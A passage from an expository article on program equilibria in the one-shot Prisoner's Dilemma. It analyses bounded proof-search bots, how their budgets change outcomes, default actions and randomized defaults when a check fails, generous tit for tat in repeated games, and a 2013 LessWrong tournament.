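CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Its match with CUPOD was another of the open problems from 2022. Critch and colleagues could rule out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, because CUPOD never exploits anyone. Duclaux and colleagues showed which searches would have to succeed for each of the remaining outcomes:

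| What the searches find, for large equal budgets | CUPOD | CIMCIC | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD's | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| CIMCIC finds no proof, but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects | Defects | Defects | 0, 0 |
| Neither finds a proof | Cooperates | Defects | −1, 3 |

The exchange of letters does not decide this match, because CUPOD and CIMCIC are not mirror images of each other.

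If CIMCIC cooperates, CUPOD can defect only if it has found a proof of the false statement that CIMCIC defects. To rule this out, CIMCIC would have to prove that the system has no such proof of up to k characters, which requires a proof of consistency. CUPOD has a similar problem, because to prove that CIMCIC defects, it would have to prove that CIMCIC's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if either search succeeds, the system has a proof of Con(n) only slightly longer than n, for n just below k. Establishing either mutual cooperation or mutual defection is thus at least as hard as answering the bounded consistency problem.

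With unlimited searches in Peano Arithmetic, the level method gives the third outcome. At level 0, CIMCIC cooperates and CUPOD defects, but from level 1 onward CIMCIC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

### PrudentBot with a finite budget

Critch and colleagues also asked whether a PrudentBot with a finite budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. It cooperates if it can find a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and another of at most k characters that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

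PrudentBot must verify that its opponent defects against DefectBot. DUPOC and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot only after a failed search, so PrudentBot needs a failure certificate before it can cooperate with DUPOC or with its own copy.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how PrudentBot plays against fourteen programs, including its own copy. If no failure certificate fits into the budget, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen, as DefectBot would. If the certificates do fit, it reaches mutual cooperation with DUPOC, CIMCIC, its own copy and EBot, which tests its opponent by simulation. Whether they fit is an open question, so two copies of PrudentBot could get either 0 or 2 each.

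Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem in the unlimited case by using PA+1 for the condition about DefectBot. A finite PrudentBot could instead use a budget of k for the proof that the opponent cooperates and a larger budget, a suitable polynomial in k, for the proof about DefectBot. A failure certificate then fits into the larger budget. This variant does not come from a published paper, but known results support it.

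Each copy must also prove, within k characters, that the other will find its certificate, but it does not have to write the certificate out. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) cites a theorem of Pudlák's that polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) follow a fixed recipe, and that even a weak system can prove the recipe works for every n. A short proof can therefore establish that the certificate exists. A proof that both copies cooperate would then make both cooperate, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists for large k. The larger budget adds no risk of exploitation, because PrudentBot still has to prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

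### What changes when one program has a larger budget

An opponent whose budget is larger than a lenient program's can find certificates that would not fit in the lenient program's budget. If DUPOC's budget is a large enough polynomial in CupodTrollBot's, DUPOC can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Both programs then cooperate, whatever the answer to the bounded consistency problem.

CUPOD(k) and DUPOC(K) also cooperate with each other if K is much larger than k. In the simplest case, the number K itself takes more than k characters to write. A proof is always at least as long as its conclusion, so CUPOD(k) cannot prove that DUPOC(K) defects, and it cooperates by default. DUPOC(K) can easily prove that CUPOD(k) will cooperate, using the same fact about proof length, so it cooperates too. This case requires an enormous difference between the budgets, but a polynomial difference is probably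 enough for mutual cooperation, since failure certificates have polynomial length.

Exchanging the letters gives the result when CUPOD has the much larger budget. Mutual cooperation becomes mutual defection.

| Budgets | DUPOC's payoff | CUPOD's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | −1 |
| DUPOC's much larger | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD's much larger | 0 | 0 |

Two step-limited simulators with opposite defaults get the same payoffs in each of these cases. In both settings, the program with the larger budget can work out the other's default action, and it responds with the same action.

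The best budget for CUPOD therefore depends on its opponent. CUPOD does best against DUPOC with a budget much smaller than DUPOC's, but against AntiBot it needs a budget much larger than AntiBot's to prove that AntiBot defects and get 0 instead of −1. If the game gives every program the same budget, CUPOD gets −1 against both.

CoopFirst(C), a different lenient design, can solve the problem with DUPOC. When the two meet with the same large budget, CoopFirst(C)'s search for a proof of cooperation succeeds, so DUPOC can verify that CoopFirst(C) cooperates without needing a failure certificate. Against AntiBot with the same budget, both of CoopFirst(C)'s searches fail, so it cooperates by default and still scores −1.

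## The costs of cooperating or defecting by mistake

CoopFirst loses one point against AntiBot when it cooperates by default and two points against GuardedDUPOC when it defects by default. A program's author must choose one default for all the opponents that a check leaves unresolved. The better choice depends on how common each kind of opponent is and how many points each mistake loses.

### Why defecting seems better at every probability

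If an unresolved opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p, a program that cooperates gets 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3p − 1. A program that defects gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3p. Defecting earns one point more on average whatever p is, so on this calculation false defection never lowers the program's average payoff. Even if 90 percent of unresolved opponents cooperate, defecting earns an average of 2.7 and cooperating only 1.7.

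The calculation has three premises: the player cares only about their own points, the players meet only once, and the opponent acts the same way under either default. The third premise can fail in a program game, because the opponent reads the program, including its default, before acting. Duclaux and colleagues give the same explanation for why cooperation between two copies of DUPOC is stable.

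The corrected calculation uses two probabilities: p_C, the probability that the opponent cooperates if the program's default is to cooperate, and p_D, the probability that it cooperates if the default is to defect. Cooperating by default earns 3p_C − 1 on average and defecting earns 3p_D, so cooperating is better when p_C − p_D is greater than 1/3. With these payoffs, the better default depends only on how much the choice of default changes the opponent's probability of cooperating.

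The opponent reads the default and responds to it, so the author's choice influences the opponent's action. This avoids a dispute among philosophers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over a similar calculation for two people who think exactly alike. One side argues for cooperating because a player's own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. The other side replies that neither player's choice causes the other's, so each should defect.

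A program cannot wait until its opponent has read its code and then decide to defect, because its last line is part of the code the opponent read. People can change their minds, and the encyclopedia notes that those who announce conditional intentions may later have reason to ignore them. The philosopher Peter Danielson accordingly treated the problem as designing an agent that does well against many likely opponents.

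### Three kinds of unresolved opponent

The author can divide the opponents that leave the check unresolved into three groups, whose shares a, b and c add up to 1.

| Unresolved opponent | Share | Payoff from cooperating by default | Payoff from defecting by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the default and matches it | a | R = 2 | P = 0 |
| Defects regardless | b | S = −1 | P = 0 |
| Cooperates regardless | c | R = 2 | T = 3 |

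A simulator with a much larger step limit is a matcher, because it runs the program until it reaches its default action and then copies that action. A program that counts to a million belongs to the second group if it then defects and to the third if it then cooperates.

Cooperating by default earns aR + bS + cR on average, and defecting earns aP + bP + cT. Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperating by default pays when

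a(R − P) > b(P − S) + c(T − R).

The left side is what the program gains from matchers by being lenient. The right side is what it loses to defectors, plus what it gives up by not exploiting unconditional cooperators.

With the standard payoffs, this becomes 2a > b + c. Since b + c = 1 − a, cooperating by default is better when a is above one third. If half of the unresolved opponents match the program's move, 30 percent defect regardless and 20 percent cooperate regardless, cooperating earns an average of 1.1 per unresolved game and defecting earns 0.6. If only 20 percent match, half defect regardless and 30 percent cooperate regardless, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting earns 0.9.

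An ideal program would cooperate with the matchers and defect against everyone else, for an average of 2a + 3c. Under Danielson's rule of "reciprocal cooperation", which has this aim, a program cooperates if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects. A program with an unresolved check cannot apply the rule because it cannot tell matchers from other players. A lenient default falls short of the ideal by b + c, and a strict default by 2a.

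*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) derives the same threshold for human players. A player who cooperates gives up c, and the other player gains b. The paper's letters do not stand for the shares above. A player who intends to cooperate expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and believes that if they switched to defection, the other would notice with probability α and defect in return. Cooperating is rational if αβb ≥ c. In the standard payoffs, b is 3 and c is 1, so αβ must be at least one third. The product αβ corresponds to the share of matchers, who cooperate but would have defected on a defector. For example, if 60 percent of opponents would cooperate with a lenient program, cooperating is rational only if at least five ninths of those would detect a strict program and defect on it.

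Capraro and Halpern used the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can detect a change of mind. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others do notice. Such a belief can be correct for programs with visible source code.

A possible fourth group of opponents does the opposite of the default. DBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, cooperates with DefectBot and defects against CooperateBot. Against such an opponent, a lenient program gets −1 and a strict one gets 3. If these opponents make up 10 percent of unresolved opponents, the share of matchers has to exceed 43 percent instead of 33 for leniency to score higher. They should be rare, because an opponent that detects a strict default gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating.

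### How the payoffs move the threshold

The one-third threshold depends on the payoffs. The last two columns of the table give the share of matchers above which leniency is better in two extreme cases.

| T, R, P, S | Leniency pays if | Threshold if all non-matchers defect | Threshold if all non-matchers cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 2a > b + c | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2a > b + 2c | 1/3 | 1/2 |
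| 3, 2, 0, −4 | 2a > 4b + c | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 0, −10 | 2a > 10b + c | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 10, 9, 0, −1 | 9a > b + c | 1/10 | 1/10 |

With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator gains two points, while being exploited loses one. An unconditional cooperator therefore counts more heavily against leniency than an unconditional defector does. If 40 percent of unresolved opponents match the program's move, 50 percent always defect and 10 percent always cooperate, leniency earns 1.5 and strictness 1.4. In a friendlier population, where 40 percent still match but 10 percent always defect and 50 percent always cooperate, leniency earns 2.7 and strictness 3.0, because there are more cooperators to exploit.

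A harsher sucker payoff has the opposite effect, because a lenient program loses more to each defector. When S is −10, five matchers are needed to offset one defector. In a population of 50 percent matchers, 10 percent defectors and 40 percent unconditional cooperators, leniency does better at the standard payoffs, but strictness does better at S = −10. An author facing a small chance of a disastrous loss therefore has reason to be strict even if most unresolved opponents would match. A large benefit from mutual cooperation can justify leniency even if matchers are uncommon, as the last row shows.

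### Whether opponents can foresee the default

An opponent belongs to the matching group only if it can work out what the program's default is and that the program will use it. The default is easy to read when the source code is visible, but an opponent with the same budget often cannot prove that the check will fail. A conditional cooperator that cannot foresee the default plays its own, which puts it among the programs that defect or cooperate regardless. If 60 percent of unresolved opponents are written to match but only half of those can foresee the default, the effective share of matchers is 30 percent, and strictness yields a higher payoff.

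Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent then cannot reward or punish the change. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this extreme case, equilibria in which players do not randomize over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, so the naive calculation is correct.

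Their example is an opponent that can't read a program and can only test it on sample inputs. A player can then change what the program does on untested inputs without being caught. Defaults are especially easy to hide from such tests, since a program uses its default only against opponents that are hard to analyze. A tester who tries CooperateBot, DefectBot and a few other simple programs may never see the default.

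### How opponents respond to a common default

The calculation treats the shares as fixed, but other authors can change their programs once they know which default is common. Against a lenient program whose check will fail, a matcher gets 2 and a defector gets 3. Against a strict program, both get 0. An author who expects to meet only programs with unresolved checks therefore never gets a lower payoff by replacing a matcher with a defector.

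This can quickly remove the advantage of leniency. With 50 percent matchers, a lenient default earns half a point more per unresolved match than a strict one. If half of the matchers' authors switch to defection, the share of matchers falls to 25 percent, and the lenient default earns a quarter of a point less than the strict one.

Matchers survive more easily if some programs can analyze them. Suppose that a share x of an author's opponents are lenient programs that cannot predict the author's program, and the rest are conditional cooperators that can. A matcher scores 2 against every opponent. A defector scores 3 against the lenient programs and 0 against the rest, for an average of 3x, so it does better than a matcher only when x exceeds two thirds. Leniency can therefore be common without attracting many defectors, as long as enough other programs can detect defection.

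A strict default also changes the shares by giving authors who want to cooperate a reason to write programs that others can analyze. A matcher whose cooperation is easy to verify gets 2 instead of 0. As those authors' programs leave the unresolved group, defectors make up a larger share of it. Strictness then looks increasingly justified against the remaining opponents, even if it would have been a poor choice at the start.

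### What a larger budget gains and costs

A program with a larger budget has to use its default less often, and how much it gains depends on which default it has. Suppose a program cooperates with every opponent it can show to be cooperating. If its default is lenient, it gains a point for each defector it newly identifies and nothing from anyone else, because it was already cooperating with them. If its default is strict, it gains two points for each matcher with which it now establishes cooperation, but loses a point for each unconditional cooperator it would otherwise have exploited.

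The standard payoffs ignore the time that computing takes. The model described earlier reduces a program's payoff with each step it runs, and Fortnow suggests multiplying the payoff by about 1 − 10⁻¹² per step. Adding one point to each standard payoff avoids negative values and makes mutual cooperation worth 3 and mutual defection 1. A check of 10 billion steps then reduces the 3 points to 2.97. A check of a trillion steps reduces them to about 1.1, barely more than the 1 point for immediate mutual defection. DUPOC(10)'s alphabetical search through as many as 10²⁰ texts would leave practically nothing.

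Costly computation also weakens the equilibrium between two copies of DUPOC. Because DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot, either player could submit CooperateBot instead, receive the same cooperation and save the cost of the search. The other player would then do better by submitting DefectBot. Fortnow's equilibrium programs avoid this problem by comparing texts and punishing any program that differs from the expected one. Halpern and Pass (2014) note in *Algorithmic Rationality* that adding costs of computation can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium, although they also give conditions under which one exists.

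Fortnow's discussion of chess suggests how an author might choose a budget. Searching every possible continuation would take more time than winning is worth, so a player whose payoff shrinks with time spent would do better to look a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the position. A program with a budget and a default works similarly, but its author makes the estimate in advance and applies it to every opponent the program cannot predict within its budget.

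### Honest complexity and deliberate obscurity

The shares also depend on why the check failed. Some programs are hard to analyze because their programmers needed a complicated design. Cooper and colleagues note that a proof search may fail on a large neural network whether or not the network cooperates. A simulator can fail on other simulators as well as on programs that stall on purpose.

A program cannot tell which kind of opponent it is facing from the length or tidiness of the opponent's code. AntiBot, which always defects, and CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with almost everyone, are both a few lines long and contain no disguised code.

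A larger budget helps a program resolve honest opponents more than evasive ones, because an author who wants to avoid analysis can make a program harder to analyze as budgets grow. Suppose a program meets 90 matchers and 10 deliberately unreadable defectors. With a small budget, it fails to resolve 18 of the matchers and all 10 defectors. Leniency earns 26 points from these 28 opponents, and strictness earns none. With a larger budget, only 4 matchers and the same 10 defectors remain unresolved. Leniency now loses 2 points, so strictness is better.

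| 100 opponents | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates by default | 170 | 170 |
| Defects by default | 144 | 172 |

The totals include 2 points from every matcher that the program resolves. In this example, a lenient default with a small budget scores only 2 points less over 100 matches than a strict default with a large budget. The larger budget is therefore worthwhile only if the extra computing uses resources worth less than 0.02 points per match.

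### The case for defecting by default

Critch and colleagues make the most developed case for strictness. DUPOC is safe from exploitation, and it cooperates with a broad class of programs, those that always cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Because it defects against code it cannot analyze, programmers who want its cooperation have reason to write readable programs and to reward readability in others. Critch and colleagues suggest that DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on a population for this reason, but they leave the conditions under which this would happen as an open problem.

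This argument is stronger than an appeal to caution alone because it does not assume that most unresolved opponents are defectors. Even if most are honest, a strict default may lead their authors to write programs that can be checked. The argument does assume that they can. Someone who submits a neural network may have no way to make its cooperation provable. A CUPOD's author must change its design to satisfy a DUPOC with the same budget, and until then the DUPOC exploits the CUPOD's cooperation.

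Demanding too much certainty can also prevent cooperation between programs that would both benefit from it. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with programs that, like their partially informed DUPOC, cooperate only if a suitable opponent is probable enough. When the programs received signals based on how programs behave and the required probability was 50 percent, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared once the signals removed 14 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 80 percent, the signals had to remove 48 percent. When the programs required certainty, full cooperation was possible only if the signals identified the opponent exactly. The experiment tested uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but caution after a failed check can do the same kind of harm.

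### The case for cooperating by default

The best-known argument that uncertainty favors cooperation comes from evolutionary psychology. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011), simulated agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas with only an imperfect clue about whether they would meet the same partner again. Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents, and more successful agents left more offspring. At the start, agents defected whenever they judged a meeting to be one-shot.

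In one set of runs, cooperating gave the partner three times what the cooperator gave up, as it does with the standard payoffs. Agents who judged a meeting to be one-shot were wrong 16 percent of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87 percent of the meetings they judged to be one-shot when repeated relationships lasted 5 rounds on average, and in 96 percent when they lasted 10.

Defecting by mistake can lose far more points than cooperating by mistake. Against a partner who plays tit for tat for 10 rounds, cooperating earns 20 points and always defecting earns 3, so defecting by mistake loses 17 points. Cooperating by mistake in a one-shot meeting loses 1 point. A 16 percent chance of losing 17 points is worse on average than an 84 percent chance of losing 1.

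This argument does not carry over directly to program games. If the relationship lasts only one round, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3, so the supposed mistake of defecting gains a point. A one-shot program game has no later rounds in which a partner could respond, so defecting loses points only against matchers. False defection on a matcher loses 2 points and false cooperation with a defector loses 1, a ratio of 2 to 1 rather than 17 to 1. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) also reach a less favorable conclusion about the evolutionary argument itself in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*.

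Authors who care about their opponents' payoffs have another reason to be lenient. Cooperating with a defector or an unconditional cooperator loses the program 1 point and gives the opponent 3. With a matcher, both players gain 2. An author who values an opponent's point at more than a third of their own should therefore cooperate by default, whatever the shares of each type of opponent. This could apply to an organization that submits programs for many of its members, since cooperating raises its total by 2 points even when one member's program exploits another's.

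A lenient program gives defectors a reason to become unreadable, because an unreadable defector gets 3 from it, while a defector it can identify gets 0. The program's author can weaken this incentive by making it cooperate with unreadable opponents only some of the time, which still preserves some cooperation with matchers.

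## Randomizing when the check fails, and the comparison with forgiveness in repeated games

When its check fails, a program with a randomized default cooperates with probability q and defects with probability 1 − q. Setting q = 1 gives the lenient default, and q = 0 gives the strict one.

### Why randomizing earns nothing extra against fixed opponents

Suppose again that a share a of the unresolved opponents match the program's default, a share b always defect and a share c always cooperate. A matcher that foresees a randomized default also cooperates with probability q, using its own random numbers. With the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 points when the opponent cooperates and pays 1 point for cooperating. The program therefore averages 2q against matchers, −q against defectors and 3−q against unconditional cooperators, which comes to

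3c + q(2a − b − c).

This is a straight line in q, so the highest payoff is always at one end. For example, with 50 percent matchers, 30 percent defectors and 20 percent unconditional cooperators, q=½ earns 0.85, halfway between the 0.6 of a strict default and the 1.1 of a lenient one. An author who knows the shares and knows they will not change can always do at least as well with a pure default.

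With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the line becomes a slight curve because the program and a matcher flip separate coins and sometimes choose different actions. When they do, they get 5 points between them, which is more than 4, the average of the 6 points they share when both cooperate and the 2 when both defect. If 40 percent of opponents match, 50 percent defect and 10 percent cooperate regardless, a program that always defects when the check fails earns an average of 1.4, one that always cooperates earns 1.5, and one that cooperates with probability q=⅝ earns about 1.56. The advantage of randomizing disappears if matchers can copy the result of the program's coin flip.

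### How much leniency removes the reward for hiding

The stronger reason to randomize is that other authors may change their programs in response to the default. Consider an author who could submit a readable cooperator, meaning one whose cooperation the program can verify. It would earn R. The same author could instead submit an unreadable defector, which would earn T with probability q and P otherwise. The author gains nothing from the unreadable defector as long as

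qT + (1−q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R−P)/(T−P).

This cap on q is 2/3 with the standard payoffs and 1/2 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It does not depend on the sucker payoff S, because a defector never receives S. An author who faces a disastrous S may still want a q far below the cap.

Suppose a program meets 80 readable cooperators, 12 unreadable matchers and 8 unreadable defectors. It scores 160 points with a strict default, 169.6 with q=0.6 and 176 with a lenient default. But under the lenient default, each readable cooperator's author could gain a point by switching to an unreadable defector, and each switch lowers the program's score by three points. After three switches the lenient program has 167 points, fewer than the 169.6 it would have with q=0.6. At q=0.6, the same switch would lower the author's payoff from 2 to 1.8.

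If making a program readable lowers its author's payoff by half a point, the readable cooperator earns only 1.5, and the cap on q falls to 1/2. The cap rises if only a share x of opponents use the randomized default and the rest defect on anything unreadable. An unreadable defector then averages 3qx, so the condition becomes qx ≤ 2/3. If x is 0.8, q can be as high as 5/6. If x is 2/3 or less, authors have no reason to make their programs unreadable, even if the default always cooperates.

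The cap does not influence authors who cannot make their programs readable. Against a program with q=0.6, an opaque neural network gets 1.2 points by matching the default and 1.8 by defecting. If all 12 matchers in the example switched to defection, the program's score would fall to 148, below the 160 that a strict default guarantees against these opponents.

The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues about undetectable changes explains the difference. A program can reward or punish only what it can observe. It can tell a readable cooperator from an unreadable defector, but it can't tell whether an unreadable opponent is a cooperator or a defector. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in contract economics that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the other party did.

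### A randomized default in a program that searches for proofs

CoopFirst, the program with two proof searches, can also use a randomized default. Its first search then looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates whatever random numbers the two programs draw, and its second looks for a proof that the opponent defects whatever they draw. This version does not come from a published paper either, but the bounded Löb theorem applies to two copies as before. A short proof of certain cooperation would make both copies cooperate before they reached the line that draws a random number, so by the theorem such a proof exists once k is large enough. This holds for any q, so two copies get 2 points each even if q is small.

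The cap also determines whether these two copies are a program equilibrium. An opponent gets 2 if CoopFirst proves that it cooperates, and 0 if CoopFirst proves that it defects. Any other opponent faces cooperation with probability q and gets at most 3q. For large k, no player can gain by switching as long as q is at most 2/3. If q is higher, a player can get more than 2 by switching to AntiBot with the same budget, because CoopFirst cannot prove whether that program cooperates or defects. ε-grounded FairBot randomizes before checking instead of after, but it has the same limit because it cooperates with a constant defector with a fixed probability.

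Partial leniency can do worse than either pure default against an opponent that requires certainty. GuardedDUPOC, which searches in a stronger proof system, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. With unlimited searches, it treats every q below 1 in the same way as a strict default:

| CoopFirst's default | CoopFirst's payoff | GuardedDUPOC's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | 0 |
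| q = 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| q = 1 | 2 | 2 |

### When probable cooperation is enough

A program can instead search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Critch and colleagues designed a probabilistic DUPOC that does this, because people often asked whether cooperation in their results depends on the rigidity of logic. If the program finds a proof, it cooperates with probability q. If it finds none, it defects. It therefore randomizes only when the search succeeds, and its default is still strict.

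Two copies again satisfy the condition of the bounded Löb theorem, because a proof that each cooperates with probability at least q would make each cooperate with probability q. For large k, both searches therefore succeed. Critch and colleagues show that when q is at least one half, the probability that both copies cooperate is at least 2q−1. Each copy defects with probability 1−q, so the probability that at least one defects is at most 2(1−q). If their random numbers are independent, the probability that both cooperate is q².

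At q=0.9, the two figures are 80 and 81 percent. Each player averages 1.8 points in both cases, because with the standard payoffs the average depends only on how often each player cooperates. At q=0.5, the general guarantee falls to zero, while independent copies still cooperate with each other a quarter of the time.

The probabilistic DUPOC can receive the sucker payoff in a single match. When two copies play each other with q=0.9 and independent random numbers, each cooperates while the other defects in 9 percent of matches. But no opponent can take advantage of the program on average. It cooperates only with opponents that cooperate at least 90 percent of the time, and against them it averages at least 1.8 points. An opponent also averages at most 1.8, which it gets by cooperating exactly 90 percent of the time. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium for large k.

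### Forgiveness in repeated games

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, forgiveness means cooperating with some probability after the other player has defected. Game theorists developed the idea for players who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose two players use tit for tat, and player A defects by accident in round 10.

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
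| Player B | C | C | D | C | D |

Each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 1 point per round instead of 2. Another error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and a further error can restart the alternation. Errors end cooperation as readily as they restore it, so in a long game all four combinations of actions are equally common, and the average payoff is (R+P+S+T)/4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. With the standard payoffs this is 1 point, half of what the players would get without errors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2.25 instead of 3, the 25 percent loss that Discover's *Forgiveness Math* mentions.

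Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average, because each feud then lasts longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat performs drastically worse with even arbitrarily little noise, and that some unconditional generosity fixes this.

Generous tit for tat, as Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later named it, always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with probability g after a defection. If g is 2/3, an accidental defection provokes retaliation one third of the time, and each retaliation provokes another one third of the time, so an error leads to only half a retaliation on average. If each player makes an error in 1 percent of rounds, two generous players average about 1.97 points per round, compared with 1 for two ordinary tit for tat players.

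Too much generosity rewards defection. The rate that Molander derived, and that Nowak and Sigmund used in 1992, is the smaller of two limits:

g = min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}.

The limit 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) on g removes the expected gain from a single defection. A player who defects once against a generous player gains T−R. If the defector then cooperates again, the generous player retaliates with probability 1−g, and retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by R−S. The defector gains nothing on average if (1−g)(R−S) is at least T−R.

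Constant defection gains nothing over mutual cooperation if the generous player's probability of forgiving, g, is at most (R−P)/(T−P). A constant defector gets T in each round when the generous player forgives and P otherwise, so its average payoff is gT + (1−g)P, which must not exceed R. The same calculation applies to the unreadable defector, because a randomized default also gives it cooperation with a fixed probability.

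| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Limit for a single defection | Limit for constant defection | Forgiveness rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the forgiveness rate for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as 25 percent, but its formula yields one third. The one-third rate matches Sigmund's advice in Discover to forgive one defection in three on average.

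The two limits are equal with the standard payoffs because cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the threshold for any game in which these amounts are c and b. A player who cooperates once more loses c points but raises the chance that a generous partner cooperates in the next round by 1−g. This is worthwhile if b(1−g) is greater than c, so the upper limit on g is 1−c/b, or 2/3 when b=3 and c=1.

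Errors make forgiveness more useful but also lower the limit on it, because they weaken the connection between what a player intends and how the partner responds. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a limit of 1 − c/((1−2ε)b) for games in which players take turns and err with probability ε. With b=3 and c=1, an error rate of 10 percent reduces the limit from 67 to 58 percent.

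The formula does not guarantee that a population will become generous. Most of Nowak and Sigmund's simulated populations ended in constant defection. Generous tit for tat took over only if the starting population included a strategy very close to ordinary tit for tat, which first drove out the defectors. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who gradually adjusted their strategies to raise their own payoffs, in a game with a limit of one half. Forgiveness collapsed in every population. Populations in which all players learned at the same rate ended in constant defection, but those with widely varying learning rates recovered and reached generous tit for tat, because slow learners kept reciprocating cooperation while others abandoned it.

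### Accidents and deliberate unreadability

Errors in the repeated game happen at the same rate however forgiving the players are. In a program game, though, a more lenient default can leave more checks unresolved, because authors can choose to write unreadable programs.

A player in a repeated game can also defect on purpose and pass it off as an error. Generous tit for tat responds to the defection itself, so when g is below both limits, its opponent does better by cooperating than by faking errors. A randomized default responds only to the failure of the check. When q is below the cap, a program gains nothing by becoming unreadable, but one that is already unreadable still gets more by defecting than by cooperating.

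Leniency has an upper limit in program games, as it does in repeated games, but the incentive to cooperate does not carry over. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program can cooperate with probability at most one half when its check fails, while a player in a repeated game can forgive a defection with probability at most one third. The repeated-game limit is lower because it must also deter players from defecting once and then returning to cooperation, which a player with only one move cannot do.

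### Later rounds

Forgiveness helps a player in a repeated game because it restores cooperation in later rounds. Suppose player A defects by accident, and 20 rounds remain with no further errors. If player B forgives the defection, both cooperate from then on and B gets 40 points. If B retaliates and continues with tit for tat, the two take turns defecting and B gets 20. Forgiving gives B one point less in the next round but 20 more overall.

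In a one-shot program game, no later rounds can make up for that lost point, so the gain from leniency must come from opponents that match the default. Frequent accidental failures do not by themselves show that leniency is beneficial, because a program may accidentally fail to predict an opponent whose action does not depend on the default.

### Echoes in rounds and in predictions

A mistake can spread through nested simulations much as it spreads through the rounds of a repeated game. With the gas allotments described earlier, the innermost simulation runs out of gas first. If it defects by default, the programs above it copy the defection all the way up to the real game.

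Forgiveness can fix this. If each program cooperates with probability 2/3 when its simulation returns "defect", the defection passes through one level with probability 1/3 and through five levels with probability 1/243, about 0.4 percent. But the program also cooperates with DefectBot two thirds of the time, and so loses 2/3 of a point on average.

This resembles generous tit for tat more closely than a randomized default does, because the program forgives a defection it has predicted. A randomized default applies when the simulation returns nothing, so there may be no defection to forgive.

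Even a small chance of error can rule out the proof that two copies of a program need in order to cooperate, although proof searches do not pass an action up through a series of levels in this way. Suppose a fault in the machine running the programs randomly turns one in ten cooperative moves into defection. Neither of two copies of DUPOC could then prove that the other was certain to cooperate, so both would always defect and get 0. If two copies of the probabilistic DUPOC take the fault into account and look for a proof that the other cooperates with at least 90 percent probability, they find one for large k and average 1.8 points each. Unlike a more lenient default, this tolerance does not help opponents whose cooperation the program cannot verify at all.

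## What tournaments and simulated populations show

The better default depends on what share of unresolved opponents match the program's action and what share act the same way whatever it does. Those shares depend on which programs people submit, so calculation alone cannot determine them. Two tournaments on the online forum LessWrong give some evidence about what people submit. Simulated populations, in which successful programs become more common, show which programs last.

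### A tournament with a ten-second limit

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot program game on LessWrong. Duclaux and colleagues later took some of their programs from this game. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Every entry played every other entry once, but not a copy of itself, and the entry with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

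Entries could simulate their opponents, so some were likely to run out of time. A program that returned neither letter received the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector. With the payoffs used here, the rule works out as follows:

| The opponent | Payoff of the program that returns nothing | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Defects | −1 | 0 |
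| Also returns nothing | −1 | −1 |

A program that returns nothing always scores one point less than if it had defected, while its opponent scores what it would have scored against a defector. Mennen chose these payoffs so that no entrant would have a reason to let a program hang or to trick another program into hanging.

The rule gave simulators a good reason to have a default action. Several entrants ran their simulation alongside a timer and defected if the timer ran out first. Against an opponent that never returned an action, defecting by default earned one point more than cooperating.

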